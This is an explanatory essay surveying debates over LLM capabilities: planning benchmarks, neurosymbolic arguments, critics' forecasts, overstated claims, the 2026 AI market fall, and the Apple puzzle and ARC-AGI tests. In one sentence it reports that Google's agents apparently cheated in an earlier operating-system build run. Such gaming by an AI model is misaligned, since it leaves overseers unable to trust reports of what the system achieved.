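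The claim that "LLMs can't plan" is therefore out of date, but Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and a user without a verifier would not have known which ones. LLMs can also be poor at noticing that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that four models recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan, but only 40% when it acted step by step, often without checking the current situation first. Some of these models were old and small, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do.

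Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer one explanation for such uneven results. They found that planning needs two abilities that can't make up for each other, so the chance of success is roughly

P = P(judging individual steps) × P(seeing what is reachable)

If a model has a 90% chance of success on the first ability, judging steps, and 30% on the second, it succeeds overall 27% of the time. Perfect judgement of steps would raise this only to 30%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the leading models.

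Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that LLMs can't improve their plans by criticising them. When GPT-4 checked its own answers to puzzles like map colouring, it did worse because it rejected correct answers. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-criticism raised newer models' success rate in Blocksworld. It still can't guarantee that a plan is correct.

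### Who gets the credit?

Marcus regards any system in which an LLM relies on ordinary code as neurosymbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he applies this definition to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he describes as classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

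The leak shows that the product contains symbolic code, but not how much that code contributes. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with a much simpler harness, and an older model with the same harness. Almost all software contains if-then rules, so by Marcus's standard hardly any commercial LLM product is a pure LLM. His criticisms of pure LLMs would then have little bearing on the products people use.

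Others say that the LLM does the creative work and the checker only filters out bad attempts. A filter can help only if the LLM sometimes finds a right answer, and it adds little if the LLM nearly always does. GPT-4 solved 35% of Blocksworld problems on a single attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would solve more than 99% within 15 attempts (1 − 0.65^15), but the actual loop with the verifier reached 82%. GPT-4 evidently couldn't solve some problems however often it tried, even with the verifier's error messages.

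The two readings lead to different predictions. If the checker is mainly a filter, a better LLM should greatly improve results in the same harness, and the checker should matter less as LLMs improve. If Marcus is right, LLMs alone should stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems, and adding symbolic parts should help more than scaling. A fair test would compare an old and a new LLM, each with and without symbolic tools, on problems written after both had finished training.

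The planning results so far mostly support the filter reading. The increase from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 245 by Gemini happened without tools. Symbolic programs can still add a lot. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, clearly beat Gemini in three of the eight domains, and such planners typically solve tasks in seconds on one processor core. Choosing the better of the two systems for each domain would have solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone.

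The effect of symbolic tools during training is much harder to test. Many training rewards come from proof checkers and program tests, so even an LLM that works without tools may have gained much of its skill from them. Measuring this effect would mean training a second large model without such rewards, which only a few companies could afford. No experiment can settle whether "neurosymbolic" is the right word for a chatbot that runs Python.

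### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* contains the best-known objection to building rules into AI systems. He argued that researchers have repeatedly tried to give machines human knowledge since the 1950s, and that general methods using more computation have kept outperforming these attempts. He singled out two such methods, search and learning, which AlphaZero combined to master Go without human games.

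Marcus says Sutton has since agreed with his criticisms of LLMs, but they still disagree about the remedy. Sutton told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

Supporters of hybrids reply that Sutton's own examples contain symbols. The chess program Stockfish combines a neural network with a search through legal moves, and AlphaGo did much the same. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs.

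Sutton's warning against building in human knowledge applies to some symbolic tools more than others. A proof checker or a search program becomes more useful with more computation, because it can test more candidates under the same small set of rules. Cyc needed people to write more facts, so it is much closer to what Sutton warned against. Marcus's case for explicit operations is therefore stronger than his case for large stores of hand-written knowledge.

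LeCun has raised a different objection, that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Standard training relies on calculating how a small change in each parameter affects the error, but a proof is simply right or wrong. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using a proof checker's result as a reward, as AlphaProof does.

Mao hopes that future systems will invent their own symbols and algorithms. Such systems would have the general rules Marcus wants without the hand-written rules Sutton objects to. The variable-like mechanisms in Llama3-70B are a small example, since nobody programmed them.

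## The case that language models are oversold

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all want to build something different from LLMs. Other critics aren't proposing an alternative, but object to what companies and commentators claim about LLMs. Some accept that LLMs are powerful but doubt that they will change the economy quickly. Others think it was a mistake to describe LLMs as intelligent at all.

### Capability is not adoption

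The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but slowly. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades and people to stay in control of it.

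"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the adoption of those products. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A new version of an LLM is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and adoption happens when law firms start using the tool widely. Better models speed up only the first step. The firms must still find out how often the tool is wrong, decide who is liable for its mistakes and change how junior lawyers work. If a capability takes one year to develop, two to turn into a product and twelve to spread, developing it ten times faster shortens the fifteen-year total by less than a year.

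Electricity followed this pattern. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories made their biggest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the factories around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Many readers had taken "normal" to mean "unimpressive", and he answered, "We're not AI skeptics". Earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had told people disappointed by GPT-5 that one weak model didn't support the normal-technology thesis. The thesis is about what happens after a model becomes capable, so by the same reasoning the Riemann proof doesn't refute it.

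Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, ten days before the proof. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", which is stronger language than "normal" suggests. Narayanan says the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates its own improvement.

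*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual impact doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it will, slow adoption only delays their replacement. The comparison with electricity is also weak in one respect, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, whereas an AI agent that can do a whole job might need little more reorganisation than hiring a contractor does. No agent is that reliable yet, so for now the comparison holds up fairly well.

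Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Some opponents of AI dislike the label "normal technology" for a different reason. Watters's talk to university teachers, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), treats the label as a rhetorical move as well as an analysis.

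Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly evidence that general AI's effects will come later than promised. It is much weaker evidence about whether LLMs can reach general AI.

### Readers who supply the meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the word "intelligence". In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they describe "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Their case builds on a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots".

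"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that when a language model's text makes sense, the reader has supplied the meaning. Readers normally assume that a text has an author who wanted to communicate something, and they work out its meaning by guessing what the author had in mind. According to the paper, a language model has learned which words go together but has nothing in mind to communicate.

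Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this a year earlier with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

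Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that chatbots, unlike the octopus, were trained on plenty of text about bears and sticks, and that they still don't understand what the words refer to. That may be true, but then the argument no longer predicts which requests a model will fail at. It also has trouble with work that can be checked, because the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof however generously a person reads it.

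The argument is stronger for essays, advice and conversation, where the only test is often the reader's impression. People have overestimated machines in this way since at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum found that users confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions. Bender and Hanna advise asking exactly what a system automates and who benefits, which is useful whatever LLMs turn out to understand.

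Gebru still holds that the industry misleads the public. In a November podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she discussed whether talk of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme, and said that AI data centres aren't really necessary. At least some of the people who talk this way seem sincere. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus, 2026). Neither sincerity nor usefulness in marketing shows whether such claims are true.

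### Language models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans call the usual discussion of LLMs as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They compare LLMs to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what many others know. A library lends out what thousands of authors have written, and a market price combines information from buyers and sellers who never meet, but neither is an intelligent agent.

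In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi call LLMs "remarkably good generative statistical models of human language". In their view, someone using an LLM is dealing indirectly with all the people who wrote its training text, though it feels like talking to a machine. With enough access to the model and its data, researchers can trace parts of an answer to particular sources. Farrell and Shalizi think AI may turn out to be very important, but as another stage in an industrial revolution that has already lasted two centuries.

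They have kept this view as models have improved. In August 2025, Farrell granted that LLMs had "certainly improved on various metrics", in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) introduces his most recent version of the view, which compares markets, bureaucracies and LLMs to a "lossy JPG" of society. A JPG saves space by discarding detail from a picture. Similarly, a price leaves out why people are buying, and an LLM's summary leaves out much of what its sources said.

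The Riemann proof is a difficult case for the library comparison, because a library holds only what has already been written. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams says is probably more than people had ever written in the language. Markets are a better comparison here, because they produce prices that no single trader had worked out, and Farrell says that such systems "go beyond" the knowledge of individuals. But an LLM that works towards a goal for hours, running programs and correcting its mistakes, looks much more like an agent than a market does, even if it has no wishes of its own.

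The comparison also sets no upper limit on what LLMs can do, since bureaucracies and markets regularly accomplish things that no individual could. Even if Farrell and his colleagues are right about what LLMs are, LLMs could still do most economically valuable work, which would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of general AI.

### How results become overstated

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. The score was 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the percentile matched figures for people who took the exam in February. Those people are an unsuitable comparison group because many of them had failed the previous July, so they tend to score lower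 than other candidates.

| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Martínez also questioned the essay marks, because the graders hadn't followed the exam board's procedure. GPT-4 probably passed, which was remarkable in 2023, but it didn't write essays like a top lawyer. We can also infer less from a model's exam score than from a person's. Someone who can pass the bar exam can usually read a long file, remember a client and ask for missing documents, but GPT-4's score was no evidence that it could do any of these.

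In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. That month Gary Marcus included it in a list of reasons to think that general AI wasn't close.

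Finding ten forgotten papers is useful, and OpenAI could have described the result that way. The mistake was also little evidence of what AI would soon do. In January 2026, AI systems solved a problem from Bloom's list that did seem to be open, and Terence Tao described the solution as more or less the AI's own work.

Claude's share of the credit for one scientific discovery is disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate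 copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups searching the same databases can find the same thing. By early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did, so its importance was uncertain. Outsiders would need the full instructions and logs to judge how much of the work Claude did.

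Google's announcement in May 2026 that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92, left similar gaps. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. Google had also caught agents apparently cheating in an earlier run, added safeguards and started again, but it didn't report the number of trial runs. Simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of code online, and Google published no check of whether the agents had copied any of it. It also didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs. Even so, the reviewers praised Google for reporting the cost, and thought the run added to the evidence that teams of agents can work for a long time without getting stuck.

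In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, this was clearly false of the software industry. Amodei said in October that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that, on a straightforward reading, the forecast was wrong even for Anthropic. AI does now write most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei correctly predicted the direction of change but overestimated its speed. A company that had dismissed its junior programmers in the summer of 2025, relying on the forecast, would have needed the timing to be right.

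### The sceptics' own forecasts

Sceptics have missed too, sometimes by more. The table below covers forecasts from both sides that are clear enough to judge.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text, however large, will learn that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it | Failed within about a year |
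| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Mostly failed |
| Marcus, August 2023 | OpenAI will lose its lead, and price wars will keep profits small | Mostly held |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Marcus, August 2024 | The collapse of the generative AI bubble may be imminent | Failed; Nvidia's shares peaked 26 months later |
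| Marcus, January 2025 | No general AI in 2025, and agents will be hyped but unreliable | Held |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within three to five years, nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030 |
| Marcus, September 2025 | The excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI is "peak bubble" | Held for Oracle, too early for Nvidia |

Marcus published his "wall" essay eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In a column for Fortune (2025), he recalled how LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman had mocked it, and argued that industry leaks in late 2024 had started to prove him right about pure scaling. He had a point about pretraining, which did stall for a while at Anthropic, but reinforcement learning kept making models much more capable in the meantime. Anyone who relied on the essay in 2022 to judge what AI would be able to do by 2026 would have been badly misled.

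His business forecasts have done better. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points out that he warned in 2023 that no company would have much of a technical advantage and that competition would push prices down. He also admits that inflated valuations "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". Timing matters a great deal in such forecasts. If the chance of a crash is 20% in any year, someone who warns of one every year has a 49% chance of being right within three years (1 − 0.8³) without knowing anything about AI.

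Other experts expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did. A week before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

Much of what both sides say can't be checked. Marcus wrote in October 2025 that "AGI is not imminent", for example, but gave no date. To his credit, he has sometimes been more precise, as in two predictions whose dates haven't arrived yet. In 2022 he named five things that AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen, and offered to bet $100,000 on it. In December 2024 he made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, over whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

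Marcus's main complaint has also changed. When AFP profiled him in May 2025 (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, The Star, 2025), he thought generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. By September 2026 he was calling for a boycott because the labs were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous". The two complaints can be reconciled, because an attack that works 1% of the time is very useful to a criminal who can try it a thousand times, whereas a bank can't use an assistant that gets 1% of its payments right. But showing that a model is unreliable no longer shows that it is unimportant. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, lists scams, disinformation and a wave of hacking among the harms, and accepts that the effects on jobs have been more modest than some people expected.

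### Who gains from each view

Developers have by far the most money at stake. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, estimated its total addressable market, the most that customers could conceivably spend on what it sells, at $28.5 trillion. AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion of that. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) compares the total with annual US output of nearly $32 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the market is worldwide and the output is only that of the US, but it gives an idea of how large a claim investors were being asked to accept.

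Critics also gain from their views. Constantin (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was warning of a "big bubble explosion" while running a start-up that bets against LLMs. Marcus sold an AI company to Uber in 2016, and his newsletter had almost 85,000 subscribers by October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book and have just founded a research organisation. These critics have far less money at stake than Anthropic, but a writer known for one position also has something to lose by abandoning it.

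A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim. Alpöge released the Riemann proof the day after his employer's shares started trading, but the timing doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof. The timing would matter much more for the enzyme or the operating system, where outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

### What businesses have gained

Surveys from 2026 show that AI is common at work but few people depend on it. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it every day.

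Profits have been slower to follow. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. This measure counts a company with a tiny gain the same as one with a huge gain, so average profits could be rising while the share stays at 37%. Companies may also find it hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed that year. Marcus blames unreliable products, and points to companies such as the payments firm Klarna that cut staff because of AI and then hired people again. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much the same figures even from reliable products if firms hadn't yet reorganised around them.

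National statistics can't tell these explanations apart. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. A rough formula shows how small a contribution from AI would be at present:

productivity gain ≈ share of work done with AI × average saving on that work

If the 16% of employees who use AI every day each save a tenth of their time, and nobody else saves any, output per hour rises by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that adds roughly half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of calculation in 2024 to estimate that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14%, for a total gain of about 0.7%.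 His estimate drew on studies of much weaker models and assumed that AI would reach few tasks, so it may well be too low.

Economic growth is an even less direct guide. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies invested heavily in AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later makes good use of its computers.

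So far the record fits the prediction of slow effects better than the predictions of rapid upheaval. The historian Lee Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a post in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, saying people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". However, these surveys mostly reflect decisions firms made before the strongest current models came out. They can't show how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job.

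### The market fall of November 2026

AI shares, which had lifted stock markets to record highs, fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that LLMs run on, peaked on 6 October. By 20 November they had lost 47.5%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the final week of that period, its worst week since March 2020. Anthropic went public that Thursday at $83 a share, in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose as high as $115.10 within hours and closed at $88.91 on Friday.

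Marcus wrote on 13 November that the numbers "sure look like a bubble popping". Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) noted that Oracle had lost about 61% since he called "peak bubble". He emphasised Nvidia's role as a lender and investor. When a chip maker invests $10 billion in a data-centre company that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the data-centre company never earns enough from its own customers, the investment loses its value and the orders stop.

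The Bank of England shared some of these worries. In its Financial Stability Report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after the fall, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

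None of this shows that the technology is weak. A share price is an estimate of future profits, discounted for the return that investors could get elsewhere. If a company pays out all its profits and they grow at a constant rate, a standard formula gives

price = next year's profit per share / (required return − growth rate)

With a profit of $4, a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, the share is worth $100. If interest rates rise and investors want 10%, it is worth $80. If they also expect growth of 4% instead of 5%, it is worth about $67. The share has then lost a third of its value, although the company's products work as well as before.

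Most of the reported causes of the fall in AI shares were not judgements on the products. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists the first rise in US interest rates in over three years, the Democrats' midterm victory after promising tougher AI regulation, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a scandal. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that an earlier drop came after voters backed limits on data centres. Investors also doubted that spending on AI could continue, which is closer to a judgement on the products, but Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast because of what Bomey calls runaway demand. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the same day Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

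Competition can also reduce the profits of a technology's makers without making the technology less valuable. Suppose an AI service saves a customer $100 a month and costs $10 to run. A company with no rivals might charge $60 and keep $50. If a price war cuts the charge to $12, the company keeps $2, and the customer is $88 better off instead of $40. The company's profit has fallen by 96% because its rivals can build the same useful service. This is close to what Marcus predicted in 2023. It is an argument against buying the companies' shares, but it doesn't count against the models themselves.

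Earlier booms ended in a similar way. The economist Carlota Perez found that past technological revolutions each went through a bubble and a crash but still left behind things like railways and personal computers (Fortune, 2025). The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. Since some bubbles leave little behind, these examples can't prove that AI will recover too, and the record prices of early October were not evidence that LLMs lead to general AI.

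A crash can still change how fast the technology improves. Supporters of LLMs extrapolate from years when spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold annually, much of it financed by debt. The Wall Street Journal expects Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, to cut back the company's investments in its own customers, and higher interest rates make new data centres more expensive. If lenders pull back for long, developers will have to train the next models with less computing power than planned.

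## Can language models solve problems unlike their training data?

Marcus, a critic of LLMs, expects them to fail on problems unlike anything in their training data, however well they do on familiar ones. On his view, newer models might solve more kinds of puzzle but should still fail on a really new kind. Supporters expect reasoning models to work through new problems step by step, so scores on unfamiliar puzzles should keep rising even when developers haven't trained the models on them.

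Outsiders can rarely prove that a problem is new to a commercial model, so researchers have tried making larger versions of familiar puzzles, training small models on data they control, and inventing games they keep secret.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", a study of reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The team chose four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, because adding pieces made each one harder and a program could check every move. Ordinary LLMs matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both scored close to zero past a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

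The Tower of Hanoi puzzle got the most attention. A player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg when needed and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus pointed out that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, told him that giving the models the solution method didn't help. Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, so Marcus thought models that couldn't solve it had only a remote chance of becoming general AI.

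To move n discs, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

moves. The table assumes that writing down a move takes ten tokens and that a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
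| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

Adding a disc to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle doubles the length of the solution without making any single move harder. The smallest disc moves every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the other turns only one legal move leaves it in place. Anyone who knows this can solve a tower of any height, given enough time.

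An accumulation of rare slips can explain only part of the decline. A model that solves seven discs 78% of the time should solve eight about 60% of the time if it slips at the same rate, but Claude hardly ever solved eight.

### The replies to Apple

Within days, Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested an explanation in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". He had started the paper as a joke, with Claude Opus as co-author, and later acknowledged that it contained mistakes, but several of its points were sound. Models sometimes broke off a long list of moves and wrote that the pattern continued, which Apple's program would mark as a failure. Claude also had a limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 discs exceeds that limit, but the solution for eight uses only 4% of it. The limit made the tallest towers impossible but can't explain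 the failures at eight discs, some of which could be due to unfinished lists.

Another of Apple's puzzles included impossible cases, which Apple counted as failures by the models. Actors and their agents had to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own agent was there too. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain reran the test in July 2025 with solvable versions, and the models managed crossings with more than 100 pairs. The same team found that output limits only partly explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, since models still failed at about eight discs even when they could give their moves in stages.

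Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and their programs were correct. This shows that the models had learned the method. But as Marcus complained, programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so writing one is no evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems. Apple's best-known result mainly concerns long, exact work on a very familiar puzzle, so a model's failure to list 255 moves is weak evidence that it can't solve unfamiliar problems.

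Software can largely fix that weakness. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the 20-disc puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Their program gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and collected votes until one answer led by a set margin. If a model is right with probability p and the required lead is k votes, the chance of choosing the wrong one of two answers is

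(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a p of 99% and a k of 4, that is about one in 96 million, so the whole solution would have no mistakes about 99% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent. The experiment shows that a weak model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can find one, because people supplied the strategy.

Marcus acknowledges that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but he argues that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that poor memory can't excuse an LLM's failure. That standard is reasonable for a system that runs a power grid, but it is too strict a test of whether a system can reason, because most people would fail it.

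Newer models have moved well past some of the limits Apple reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the planning tasks by Corrêa and colleagues are evidence against a fixed limit on the size of puzzles that models can solve. However, one of the domains used, Blocksworld, is almost as familiar as the Tower of Hanoi.

### A model with known training data

In "Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew what the training data contained. The models learned to change strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that ABCD became NOPQ. Another rotated the string, so that ABCD could become BCDA.

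When the test used the same sequence of operations as the training, the model got every answer right. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, replacing the letters twice. It was right 0.01% of the time, although it had practised replacing letters as part of other pairs. Changing the length of the strings also caused failures. A little extra training on the new cases restored the scores, which suggests that the model had learned the new pattern rather than a general rule.

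The researchers knew exactly what was new to their models, which nobody outside the labs can know about ChatGPT. However, the models were tiny and were trained on almost nothing but these two operations. With so little variety in the training data, learning each operation as a separate, reusable piece hardly helps a model. Research has found that variable-like mechanisms in transformers depend on diverse training data. The study is good evidence that a model can write plausible steps without having learned the rule behind them, but much weaker evidence that large models generally do this. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a 2026 commercial model because they don't control its training.

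### How the ARC puzzles work

The best evidence on unfamiliar problems comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in size, and all the pairs follow the same hidden rule. In an invented example, the first grid contains several blue shapes and the second contains only the largest, now red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and objects that move.

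Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* why this format is hard for both main kinds of AI. Programmers can't write the rules into a symbolic system in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary neural-network training. The designers also keep the official test tasks secret, so a model can't memorise the answers.

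The format remained difficult for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% of the hidden tasks right by trying large numbers of hand-written rules. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. LLMs without reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). o3's score fits the supporters' prediction better than the critics', since the gain came from a language model that wrote out its reasoning.

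Success on the older tests has since become harder to interpret. A lab can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden tasks then differ from the training data only in detail. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not labs intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, such as 3 to green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This strongly suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show that the hidden ones were among them.

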